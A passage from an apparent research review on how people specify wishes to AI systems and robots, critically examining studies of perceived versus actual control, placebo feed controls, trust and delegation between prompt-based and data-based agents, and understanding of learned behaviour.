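One form of assistance used a list of possible targets that the researchers supplied, and another found targets with a camera. In the shelving task, people put away bottles while someone else unloaded more onto the table. In the grasping task, they reached for an object behind two others, and the researchers left the true target off the list. Average ratings on seven-point scales were:

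| | Unaided joystick | Target list | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in control, shelving | 6.22 | 4.50 | 4.61 |
| Felt in control, grasping | 5.78 | 4.06 | 4.67 |
| Frustration, shelving | 2.50 | 2.56 | 2.06 |
| Frustration, grasping | 1.61 | 5.28 | 2.11 |

Felt control was highest with the unaided joystick, as expected from the formula, although Belsare and colleagues do not mark these differences as significant. Most people still preferred the camera-assisted robot in both tasks. It was also significantly faster than the unaided joystick at shelving and in a simpler pick-and-place task, though equal numbers preferred each in the simpler task. Three of the 18 participants preferred the unaided joystick every time.

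The grasping task shows a weakness in the control rating. Because the target was missing from its list, the robot kept steering towards the wrong objects, and people had to work against it. Yet they rated their control only slightly lower than in the shelving task, where the same kind of assistance had helped them, even though their frustration was about twice as high. A low control rating can therefore mean that someone has lost control or has gladly given some of it up.

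An earlier experiment shows that control can matter to half of the participants yet barely change the average result. In *HI-DWA*, Kalliokoski, Sakcak and colleagues (2022) had 32 people ride along with a simulated telepresence robot, a mobile camera that lets someone visit a distant place remotely. The robot drove itself to a meeting, and participants changed its path to avoid potholes and scaffolding that it could not detect. In one condition they pressed a button to take over completely. In the other they nudged the robot with a joystick while it kept steering around the obstacles it could detect.

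Nudging was faster than taking over, at 172 seconds compared with 187, and 22 of the 32 participants called it easier. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that people would prefer nudging, but participants split evenly, 16 to 16. Ten of the 16 who preferred taking over gave control as a reason. Participants as a whole, however, did not rate their control significantly differently in the two conditions. Those who preferred taking over did report more control when taking over than when nudging (1.94 compared with 2.88, on a scale where lower means more control), but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

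Their feeling had a basis in fact, because taking over let them stop the robot and nudging did not. Completion time could not reflect this advantage, since the task rewarded reaching the meeting quickly.

People can prefer direct steering for reasons other than wanting control. In *Exploring Mixed Reality for Engagement in Robotics* (Edvell, Le and Paul, 2026), eight of ten people preferred a joystick to setting destinations or drawing paths, although seven ranked setting destinations as easiest. Nine thought they performed best with the joystick and found it least frustrating, which could explain the preference as well as a wish for control could.

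### Sliders that do nothing

People may feel in control even when they are not. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When a feed didn't match their expectations, people often blamed themselves, even if the control was behaving randomly. The researchers called such controls placebos.

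A larger test found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 people browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and some had an identical slider that showed random portions of the feed. Others had a button that only swapped the first two threads, or had no slider or button. The largest estimated difference in satisfaction between any two conditions was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. In the 2018 experiment, the placebo slider had raised satisfaction by about one point.

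One explanation is that the original placebo slider gave people real control over how much they could read, even if it gave them none over popularity. Participants in 2018 saw ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up more. In the new experiment everyone could scroll for more posts, so the slider added less.

Hsu and colleagues also compared several ways a placebo could work. If people just enjoyed clicking, the swap button should have pleased them, but it made little difference. A randomly ordered feed without any control also made little difference. Satisfaction rose slightly among people who used a slider, which fits the idea that they judged the feed to be better because they expected the slider to improve it. However, people chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that the analysis missed.

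Their ratings of control alone would not have shown a researcher which slider worked and which was a placebo. Using the working slider multiplied the estimated likelihood of a high control score by 1.3, and using the placebo multiplied it by 1.5. Both effects were small, and their plausible ranges overlapped almost entirely.

The wording of the scale may be part of the problem. Among 123 Twitter users in follow-up tests and among part of the main sample, people who had a slider but didn't use it reported more control than people without one, yet were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that non-users took "I felt in control" to mean that they could act, while users took it to mean that they had changed the feed. The second item on the scale, about forces the person couldn't control, correlated only 0.36 with the first. This gives the scale a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.53, which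 is low for a scale meant to measure one thing.

Research on simple choices gives a further reason to doubt that people are easily fooled about how much control they have. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments in which people chose among options such as lottery tickets with identical odds. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances. The exceptions occurred because some people already believed the options differed.

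### Buttons on real platforms

Commercial recommender systems usually have controls that do something, but less than users might expect. TikTok lets people mark a video "Not Interested", and some users complained that the effect didn't last. According to Northeastern Global News (2026), researchers at the university tested this complaint with automated accounts. They also cloned accounts so that they could have two with identical histories take different actions and compare their feeds afterwards. The button reduced unwanted content, but Digital Trends reported in *TikTok’s “Not Interested” buttons fails you in merely a few minutes* that the content returned within minutes once an account stopped pressing it. A user would therefore see the control working if they checked the feed straight away, but might not if they checked later.

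People who feel they lack control over their YouTube recommendations seem to be largely right. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* surveyed 2,757 people about their sense of control, and they reported lacking it. The study also used recommendation data shared by 22,722 volunteers who had a "Stop Recommending" button. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups for which the button sent YouTube different kinds of feedback, or none. Feedback had a measurable effect, but Mozilla judged the effect too small to prevent unwanted recommendations.

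YouTube users had presumably seen many recommendations come back, whereas participants in the slider experiment had one minute with an unfamiliar control. Experience may therefore bring perceived control closer to actual control. But Mozilla compared overall findings, which does not establish that the people who felt least in control were those whose buttons had the least effect.

### An illusion to discount, or a good in itself?

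A sceptic would say that researchers should ignore perceived control when they compare specification methods. A designer could raise it by adding settings, and the slider results suggest that the settings would not have to work. False control can also do harm. Hsu and colleagues recall that Facebook let users limit data sharing to "Friends Only" but still shared data with apps their friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement. People who blame themselves when a fake control fails also have less reason to complain or look for something better.

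The opposing view is that control is part of what people want from a system, and accuracy does not measure it. Participants in the kitchen experiment preferred a partner they could configure even when the scores were equal. People may want to decide how a task gets done, or to be able to intervene if their wishes change, and a score based on their current wishes measures neither.

Control can also help people accept a system that performs better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own judgement and an imperfect algorithm. Participants were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the researchers tightly restricted the adjustments, and they made better forecasts as a result.

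The two views conflict most directly over control that people feel but do not have. The case for counting the feeling is weak here. People in the kitchen and forecasting experiments had real but limited influence. The best evidence that fake control also satisfies people is the 2018 result, but the effect nearly disappeared in the larger test. Researchers could learn more by telling participants afterwards that a slider was random and asking them to rate the feed again. If satisfaction fell sharply, people had valued the influence they thought they had, not just the feeling of control.

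Perceived control is worth reporting as part of a person's experience, but it cannot substitute for actual control. A study that claims a method gives people more control has to measure both.

### Ask for a change, then check it

A requested-change test pairs a person's rating of how in control they feel with an instruction whose effect researchers can observe. Suppose a creator has finished her comment filter, and the researchers ask her to make it keep sarcastic jokes. They select 70 comments that the filter currently removes, of which 20 are sarcastic jokes and 50 are not. The creator has already sorted these comments without seeing how the filter treats them, so her own judgement decides which are jokes. She then gets five minutes to change her labels, rules or prompt.

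Afterwards the researchers run the new filter on all 70 comments and calculate

control score = share of requested comments restored − share of other comments restored.

The second term is necessary because a filter that stopped removing anything would restore every joke. It also deals with random behaviour. A control that shuffles decisions should restore about the same share of both groups, for an average score of zero. Some invented results show how the score and the rating could differ:

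| | Jokes restored | Others restored | Control score | Felt control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16 of 20 | 10 of 50 | 0.60 | 5.5 |
| Labels | 8 of 20 | 5 of 50 | 0.30 | 5.5 |
| Random slider | 6 of 20 | 15 of 50 | 0.00 | 5.0 |

People rate all three methods as giving them plenty of control, but as measured by the score, prompts give twice as much as labels and the slider gives none. A high score with a low rating would mean that the method works but people can't tell.

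Researchers should ask the creator to rate her control after she edits the filter but before she sees the effects, to record what she believes. They should then show her the results and ask again, to record how she judges the evidence. Because "I felt in control" is ambiguous, they can use separate statements, such as "I was able to tell the filter what to change" and "The filter changed in the way I asked".

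A second request should go in the opposite direction, such as asking the filter to remove something it now keeps. Otherwise a method whose filters become more lenient after any edit could look controllable. Researchers should also repeat the check later without further input, since the TikTok result suggests that an instruction can work at first and soon lose its effect.

The same test works for other systems. In the kitchen game, researchers could switch the onion setting from "Discourage" to "Encourage", measure the change in the number of onions the partner adds, and subtract any change in rounds where the setting stays the same. For a robot carrying a mug, they could ask the person to keep it farther from the laptop, then measure the distance before and after, along with any unrequested changes in height or tilt.

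Researchers can test whether ratings of control reflect actual control by making the software ignore a random selection of edits and explaining this to participants afterwards. If people feel just as much in control when the software ignores their edits, their ratings are weak evidence of whether a method works. Assigning everyone the same change makes methods easier to compare. Letting people choose their own would be closer to real use, but someone who finds a method difficult might choose an easier change, which would inflate the method's score.

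## Can people tell which system deserves their trust?

A requested-change test checks how a system responds to one new instruction. Someone who leaves a system in charge also depends on its decisions in cases they never see. If they have specified the same wishes in two ways, they must judge which resulting system to leave in charge.

### Trust, belief, reliance and delegation

Suppose the video creator has built one filter from labels and another from a prompt. Researchers could measure her confidence in them in four ways:

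| Measure | What the creator does |
|---|---|
| Stated trust | Rates her agreement with "I trust this filter" |
| Belief about accuracy | Guesses how many of the filter's next 100 decisions will match her own |
| Reliance | Accepts or overrides each decision the filter suggests |
| Delegation | Picks one filter to run without her |

Stated trust and belief about accuracy are both subjective, but researchers can check only the belief against the filter's record, because a trust rating of 5 out of 7 can't be right or wrong. Studies of specification methods often ask only for a trust rating. Vanc and colleagues, for example, asked people how much they trusted the behaviour a robot had learned from them.

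People give similar answers when asked how much they trust an AI system and how accurate they think it is. Participants in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) judged 15 predictions by an AI system, and their trust in a prediction correlated at 0.87 with their estimate of its accuracy. A trust rating may therefore be little more than a vague estimate of accuracy.

Relying heavily on a system isn't necessarily wise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes reliance from appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Suppose the filter makes 20 suggestions, 15 of them right, and the creator accepts 14 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. She relies on it 90% of the time but catches only one of its five mistakes.

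### Past choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people could pick the better of two AI agents that had learned their preferences in different ways. In their preregistered online experiment, participants chose between pairs of lotteries, each with given payments and probabilities. Participants also saw summary figures, such as each lottery's average payment.

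Participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them, and could look at their earlier choices as they wrote. One agent, Data-AI, received the 13 choices. Another, Prompt-AI, received only the prompt. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Each participant picked one of the two agents to choose for them, and then made their own choices between 13 new pairs. The study's primary outcome was each agent's match rate, or how often it made the same choice as the participant on the new pairs.

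Each set of 13 questions contained two easy ones, in which one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average payment, and five hard ones. The other six tested for a well-known kind of inconsistency. Many people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second choice divides both probabilities in the first by four, so under the standard economic theory of choice a person's preference should not change.

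Everyone received $5 for finishing, plus a bonus. To set the bonus, the computer drew one of four sets of decisions about the new lotteries: the participant's own, Data-AI's, Prompt-AI's, or those of the agent the participant had picked. It then drew one of the 13 decisions in that set and played the chosen lottery for real money. Participants therefore had a reason to choose honestly, write a useful prompt and pick the agent that would serve them best.

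Ellis and Huang did not tell participants that their later choices would also be used to score the agents. Someone who knew this might have followed their own prompt to the letter, or repeated their earlier pattern of choices, to make an agent look accurate. The researchers wanted the match rate to measure people's preferences, but it would then have measured how well they could follow their own instructions.

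Of the 296 people who finished, the researchers excluded six whose prompts said nothing about their preferences and 23 who had pasted text into the prompt. The remaining 267 produced these average match rates:

| | Easy | Hard | Inconsistency tests | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-AI | 99% | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| Prompt-AI | 95% | 66% | 66% | 71% |

The overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but amounted to less than half a question per person. An agent that knew nothing about the participant reached 65%, so the prompt added six percentage points and the choices added nine. Most of that nine-point gain came from the first few choices. Two choices from the hard questions or the inconsistency tests were enough to match the prompt.

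Prompts did worse largely because people left useful information out of them. When Claude wrote a prompt from each participant's 13 choices, an agent using that prompt reached 73%, significantly higher than agents using the participants' own prompts and statistically indistinguishable from Data-AI. Claude's prompts were also more than six times as long. People wrote much more often about the "highest" payment or the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value".

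Prompts had done better in the comment study, at least on F1, probably because people find it easier to describe an unwanted comment than their own attitude to risk. But even in that study, prompts had no lead on accuracy, which is closer to match rate than F1 is.

### Who picked the better agent?

After making their own later choices, participants guessed how many of those choices each agent had predicted correctly, and earned 25 cents for each exact guess. Their delegation mostly agreed with their guesses, as 82% had delegated to an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. However, the 82% includes people who expected a tie, who would have been counted whichever agent they chose. Participants also made their guesses after delegating, so some may have adjusted them to fit their decision.

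Participants' beliefs about the agents' performance were often wrong. Those who picked Prompt-AI expected, on average, that it would do better, but Data-AI did better for them. Those who picked Data-AI were right on average about which agent was better, but greatly overestimated its lead.

The two agents made equally many correct predictions for 27% of participants. Among the rest, 56% picked the agent with the higher match rate, which does not differ significantly from the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.133). Ellis and Huang conclude that people often do not recognize which approach works better for them.

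Participants had little chance to learn which agent was better, because they delegated before either one had made a decision for them. They also had little money at stake. If each of the four sets was equally likely to determine the bonus, the chosen agent's set had a one-in-four chance of doing so. The two agents gave different answers on a quarter of the questions. The choice of agent therefore changed which lottery was played for only about one participant in 16.

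### Three questions decide

The test used to pick each person's "better" agent was also very short. A question could distinguish the two agents only if they predicted different choices, which happened on 25% of questions, or about three of the 13. So a person's better agent was usually the one that happened to be right on two of those three.

The size of Data-AI's advantage on these questions follows from the averages. Let q be the share of disagreements on which Data-AI is right. Its lead in match rate, which was 3.4 points before rounding to a whole number, is then

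0.25 × (q − (1 − q)) = 0.034,

which gives q ≈ 0.57. Now take someone for whom Data-AI really is better by this amount, and suppose that the agents disagree on exactly three questions. The chance that Data-AI wins at least two is

0.57³ + 3 × 0.57² × 0.43 ≈ 0.60.

So the test would be wrong about which agent is better in four cases out of ten. Its accuracy rises only from 60% to about 62% if the number of disagreements varies from person to person and ties are left out. Even a participant who picked Data-AI knowing for certain that it was better for them in the long run would have a 38% chance of being counted as having chosen badly.

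Data-AI did better for 46% of participants and Prompt-AI for 28%, with 27% tied. This split, which Ellis and Huang describe as substantial heterogeneity, is almost no evidence that some people are better served by prompts. By the same calculation, if Data-AI had exactly the same long-run advantage for everyone, chance alone would produce a split of about 49%, 30% and 22%.

There is some evidence of smaller differences. The standard error of the average lead was 0.009 for 266 people, which implies a standard deviation between people of about 15 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 14 points. The excess is consistent with a true standard deviation of around 5 points, although rounding in the reported standard error allows anything from zero to 7. Ellis and Huang also found that Data-AI's lead was larger among people who had made more of the inconsistent choices described above.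 They suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

If true leads vary by about 5 points around the average, the 13-question test would name the truly better agent about two-thirds of the time when it names one at all. The share of people who appear to choose well is then

apparent share = ½ + (2k − 1)(c − ½),

where c is this two-thirds and k is the share of people who pick the agent that is truly better for them. (The formula assumes that people spot small leads as easily as large ones.) With perfect knowledge, k is 1 and the apparent share is only 67%. If people are right three times in four, it is 58%. The experiment's result of 56% should therefore be judged on a scale that runs from 50% to about 67%, not to 100%.

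On that scale, the result is compatible with a wide range of abilities. About 195 people had a better agent to pick, so the margin of error around 56% runs from roughly 49% to 63%. In the formula, those limits give values of k from slightly below one-half to nearly nine-tenths. The result, with a p-value of 0.133, does not establish whether participants were guessing or most of them knew which agent suited them.

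Guessing is also a weak baseline. Choosing Data-AI for every participant would have picked the better agent in 62% of the untied cases. Participants managed 56%, no better than this rule, so the experiment gives no evidence that they knew something particular about themselves.

The result for people who picked Prompt-AI is stronger evidence of misjudgement. On average, this group was wrong about which agent did better, and averaging over a group cancels much of the luck in each person's 13 questions. This supports the claim that many people overrate their own prompts, though it does not show how many.

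### What a longer test would settle

More questions would make it easier to tell a bad decision from an unlucky one. The table shows about how often a test would favour the better agent, leaving out ties and assuming the agents still disagree on a quarter of the questions.

| Questions | Expected disagreements | True lead of 3.4 points | True lead of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 62% | 82% |
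| 52 | 13 | 71% | 94% |
| 130 | 33 | 80% | 99% |
| 520 | 130 | 94% | over 99% |

A large lead would show up clearly with 52 questions. If large leads were common and people still picked the right agent only half the time, Ellis and Huang's conclusion would be well supported. If nearly all leads were about three points, the conclusion would instead be that people failed to notice a difference that hardly affects them and takes hundreds of questions to detect. Recruiting more participants with 13 questions each would not solve this problem, because it would narrow the margin of error around 56% without raising the 67% ceiling.

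Few people would finish 520 lottery questions, and tired participants choose less consistently. Researchers could shorten the test by running both agents on several hundred lottery pairs in advance and asking each person mainly about the pairs on which the agents disagree. About 33 such questions would distinguish the agents as reliably as 130 ordinary ones. Researchers would still need some randomly chosen questions to estimate the overall match rates.

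### Does correcting a system make people trust it less?

The specification method can also affect trust apart from how well the resulting system works. Someone who corrects a system's mistakes one by one spends more time looking at them than someone who only writes a prompt, so the same error rate may seem worse to the person making corrections.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found such an effect. They showed 153 people 90 images in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around human faces. One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections after each round of 30 images. The other group only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers. The researchers had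 prepared all the boxes by hand, and nobody's feedback changed them.

People who made corrections rated the system as less trustworthy and gave lower estimates of its accuracy. This held whether accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. Participants noticed these trends when asked how the system had changed, but the trends had no significant effect on their trust.

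The experiment did not test whether feedback lowers trust regardless of the system's accuracy, because every participant saw 18 errors in 90 images and only the timing of the errors varied. Someone who based their trust on the whole session had no reason to trust an improving system more than a declining one. The group that made corrections also differed from the other in two ways, since its members corrected the system and expected it to learn from the corrections. They may have been disappointed when it made more mistakes.

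The same team, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, later separated these two explanations in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026). They kept accuracy at 80% and independently varied whether people corrected the boxes and whether they believed the system was learning. The belief made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse, which fits the idea that people remember errors better when they correct them.

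The experiment did not replicate the original effect on trust. The paper's abstract states that feedback lowered trust, but its results section reports no significant effect in this experiment, and the difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. The sample of 107 was smaller than the original one, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. The replication was also not independent, because the researchers reused the 2020 data for two of the four groups.

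Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants corrected its classifications, and others also edited its list of the five words that had mattered most. Neither kind of feedback significantly affected trust or estimated accuracy compared with giving none. Participants in all groups tended to think the system was improving, although its accuracy stayed the same. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that when people give feedback on a matter of opinion, such as which words matter most, they feel they are shaping the system to their own way of thinking, whereas when they point out a missed face, they feel they are just fixing an error. They acknowledge that the experiments did not isolate this difference. Unlike the face detector, the text system also explained its decisions.

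Giving a system feedback can make it seem worse than it is, but the evidence that this lowers trust comes mainly from one experiment on obvious errors. It is still a reason for caution when comparing labels with prompts, because if labelling draws more attention to mistakes, people may trust the label filter less even when both filters are equally accurate. Researchers could check for this by having each person review the same number of right and wrong decisions from both filters before rating them.

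The trust questionnaire in these experiments had three statements: the system performed reliably, its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's, and what it did was easy to follow. The first two are close to beliefs about accuracy and the third is closer to perceived understanding, but none measures whether the person would let the system act.

### From stated trust to reliance

People who say they trust a system more tend to rely on it more, but the relationship is loose. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and following the AI's recommendations. If both measures have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the more trusting person would also be the one who followed more advice in about 64% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% if trust were irrelevant.

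Earlier experiments found even weaker links. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), trust did not correlate significantly with reliance on the AI for participants' overall decisions. But on one part of the task, identifying the source of carbohydrates, people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its wrong answers. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a scale that included questions about trust correlated with overreliance at only 0.22.

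The way researchers measure reliance affects these figures. Accepting an AI's answer is little evidence of reliance if the person already agreed with it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore uses the switch rate, which counts how often people adopt the AI's answer after first giving a different one. Other studies measure what people intend to do. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, reports that a three-item trust scale predicted people's intention to rely on a system. This is weaker evidence than a prediction of what people did, because intentions are self-reported.

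Trust and reliance can differ for good reasons. Someone may distrust a filter but use it because the alternative is to read hundreds of abusive comments. Another person may trust it and still check its decisions because a mistake could do serious harm. Trust ratings can still be useful for comparing methods when the correlation between trust and reliance across individuals is low. If nearly everyone trusts one filter more and also leaves it unchecked more often, the ratings will favour the filter they rely on more, even though people use the scale differently. Researchers still have to observe reliance to make claims about it, since few experiments have tested whether the two measures move together across specification methods.

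People can learn how far to rely on a system if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments in which participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI assistant and could then change their answers. Some assistants had always argued for the correct answer in earlier conversations, and others had always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time.

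That experiment contrasted assistants that were always right with assistants that were always wrong, a difference that a few examples can reveal. Five sample predictions from Data-AI and Prompt-AI would contain only about one disagreement, so a participant would learn almost nothing from them about which agent to pick. To give participants a fair chance to choose, researchers would have to show them more cases in which the agents disagree, next to the choices each participant actually made.

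## Do people know what the system has learned?

To predict which cases a system will get wrong, people need to know what it has learned, not just how often it is right. A creator might know that her comment filter agrees with her about three times in four, but not that it removes every comment containing the word "shoot", including remarks about how she shoots her videos. Her perceived understanding of the filter may therefore differ from her tested understanding, which researchers measure by asking her questions about the filter that have right and wrong answers.

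### Four kinds of test

| Test | Question for the creator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a decision | Will the filter remove this comment? | She can often guess right without knowing how the filter works |
| Name the weak point | What kind of comment does it judge worst? | The filter may not have one clear weakness |
| Explain an error | Why did it remove this harmless comment? | Researchers may not know the true reason either |
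| State the rule | What makes it remove a comment? | She may know the rule but struggle to put it into words |

Wang and colleagues asked people to explain errors. In the demonstration study by Merker and colleagues, some participants misidentified the feature a robot neglected, and so failed to name its weak point. Predictions are the easiest to mark, but the choice of cases matters. Suppose the filter matches its creator's wishes on 77% of comments. If she assumes that it always agrees with her, she will correctly predict about 77% of its decisions on a random sample, even though she knows nothing about how it works.

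Researchers can prevent this by choosing equal numbers of comments that the filter correctly removed, wrongly removed, correctly kept and wrongly kept. A creator who assumed that the filter agreed with her would then be right half the time, as would one who always answered "keep". To do better, she would have to know something about how the filter's decisions differ from her own.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

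People often overestimate how well they understand everyday devices. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, after experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants used a seven-point scale to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower than at first. The overestimation was greater for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

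One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. A creator could confuse the two when she rates her understanding of a prompt-based filter. She knows how to write and edit the prompt, but may not know how the language model interprets it.

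If people rate their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain it, they have not necessarily found a gap in their knowledge of that device. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them and rated all six again. Ratings fell for all six, not just the one they had explained. Failing to explain a device such as a zipper seems to make people doubt their knowledge more generally.

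That experiment had no control group, and people often give lower ratings the second time they answer a question, whatever happens in between. In their next two experiments, Meyers and colleagues therefore added a control group that copied out a text instead of explaining something. They again found that explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of their understanding of other things. A study that asks creators to explain their filters needs a similar control group, as well as a test of understanding to show whether any lower ratings are more accurate.

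### Teaching a robot better without feeling wiser

*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) reports an experiment in which 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle similar to sudoku, played with tokens that differed in colour, shape and size. In each of up to 25 turns, a participant showed the robot three tokens and typed what they meant to teach. The robot ignored the text and learned only from the tokens. Three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", and three tokens of different shapes taught it that shapes can all differ. Participants had to work out for themselves how the robot learned.

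One group received feedback based on a mismatch score, which compared what the person had meant to teach with what the robot had learned:

mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

The score was 1 if the robot learned nothing, and one group of participants saw feedback based on the score's running average. A second group heard only whether the robot had learned something in the last turn. A third group received neither kind of feedback.

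The published formula does not fit one of the paper's examples. In that example, a person means to teach different shapes and different colours, but the robot learns only different colours. The formula gives a mismatch of 1 − 1/1 = 0, which is a perfect score, but the paper gives 0.5. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would give 0.5, so it is unclear which score participants' feedback used.

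The groups' average results were:

| | Mismatch feedback | Learned-or-not feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts taught (of 13) | 10.52 | 9.54 | 8.88 |
| "I have a correct mental model about how the RiddleBot learns" | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Agreed they had taught several concepts | 3.32 | 3.56 | 2.86 |
| Agreed they were frustrated | 4.56 | 4.28 | 4.48 |

On the rating scale, 1 meant strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement, so the group that taught the most concepts was the least confident that it understood the robot, and the group that taught the fewest was the most confident. But the ratings differed by only 0.22 points, and Richter and colleagues report neither a significance test nor the spread of the answers. If the standard deviation was about one point, a difference this small could easily arise by chance between groups of 50. It is safer to conclude that people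 taught better without feeling that they understood the robot any better.

The advantage in teaching is also less certain than it looks. Mismatch feedback clearly beat no feedback (p = 0.003), but its lead over the simpler feedback was barely significant on a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

The number of concepts taught is not a good test of understanding either. The nine colours, shapes and sizes are each a concept, as are the three rules that all the tokens differ in colour, in shape or in size. Someone who showed the robot three different tokens at random for 25 turns would teach it nearly eight of these 12 concepts, assuming that it learned every concept the tokens matched. The group without feedback did only slightly better, at 8.88 out of 13.

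Richter and colleagues interpret the mismatch group's faster teaching as a sign of better understanding, although they acknowledge that its members did not report understanding the robot better. The study could have tested understanding directly by showing participants three new tokens and asking what the robot would learn from them.

The simpler feedback may also have misled people about their success. It was positive whenever the robot learned something, even if the person had meant to teach something else. People who received it agreed most strongly that they had taught several concepts, though they had taught about one fewer concept than the mismatch group.

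### Explanations with nothing in them

People may like a system's explanations even if they learn nothing from them. A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but adds no useful information. The idea comes from experiments in the 1970s by Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared placebic explanations with useful, or "actionable", ones in a task about US Social Security, the public pension scheme. The 189 participants read about imaginary people and chose the age at which each should claim a pension to receive the most money. They practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each answer. One group also received actionable explanations, a second received placebic ones, and a third received none. For someone with a long life ahead, an actionable explanation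 was that claiming later would raise each monthly payment. The placebic version only repeated that claiming at 70 would pay the most in the long run. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without help.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

Actionable explanations led to significantly smaller test errors than placebic ones (p = 0.003). Their advantage over no explanation was significant for the bonuses participants earned for accurate answers (p = 0.036) but not for errors (p = 0.073). Placebic explanations were no better than none.

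The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice section (p = 0.099) or in their ratings of how much the placebic and actionable explanations had helped (p = 0.091). The abstract overstates this by describing the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying. Shymanski and colleagues did show that people were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, but they could not show this for the practice section. Satisfaction with practice was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in the actionable group, and a study of this size would detect a difference that small only about one time in four.

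People who were more satisfied with the practice section tended to make smaller errors in the test (r = −0.39). But one of the statements they rated was "The practice section prepared me well for the test section", and they rated it after seeing the error and bonus for every test answer. The correlation may show only that people who had just done well said they were well prepared. Satisfaction with the agent, which included statements about enjoying it, was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07).

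A specification study could check its questionnaire by giving some creators real reasons for their filter's decisions and others placebic (empty) explanations. If both groups report understanding the filter equally well, the rating is a poor guide to what they have learned.

### When learning doesn't show

Someone who teaches a robot by watching it practise has to judge its progress from its behaviour. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning by trial and error. One had to clean a room without breaking the furniture, and the other had to push a box of medicine across a table. After each of six videos, participants estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned and described what they thought it knew and how it was learning.

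On average, people judged progress well. Their estimates rose as training went on, and they correctly thought that the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the pushing robot later.

In *Grounding Insight*, however, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) reanalysed the written answers and found that some observers mistook exploration for aimlessness or dismissed gradual improvement. One wrote, "It didn't learn anything". They conclude that people seem to equate visible success with learning.

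A robot that learns by trial and error can in fact improve before its behaviour changes. The cleaning robot in their simulation stores a value Q for every move in every position, and after each move it calculates an error:

δ = r + γQ(next move) − Q(this move)

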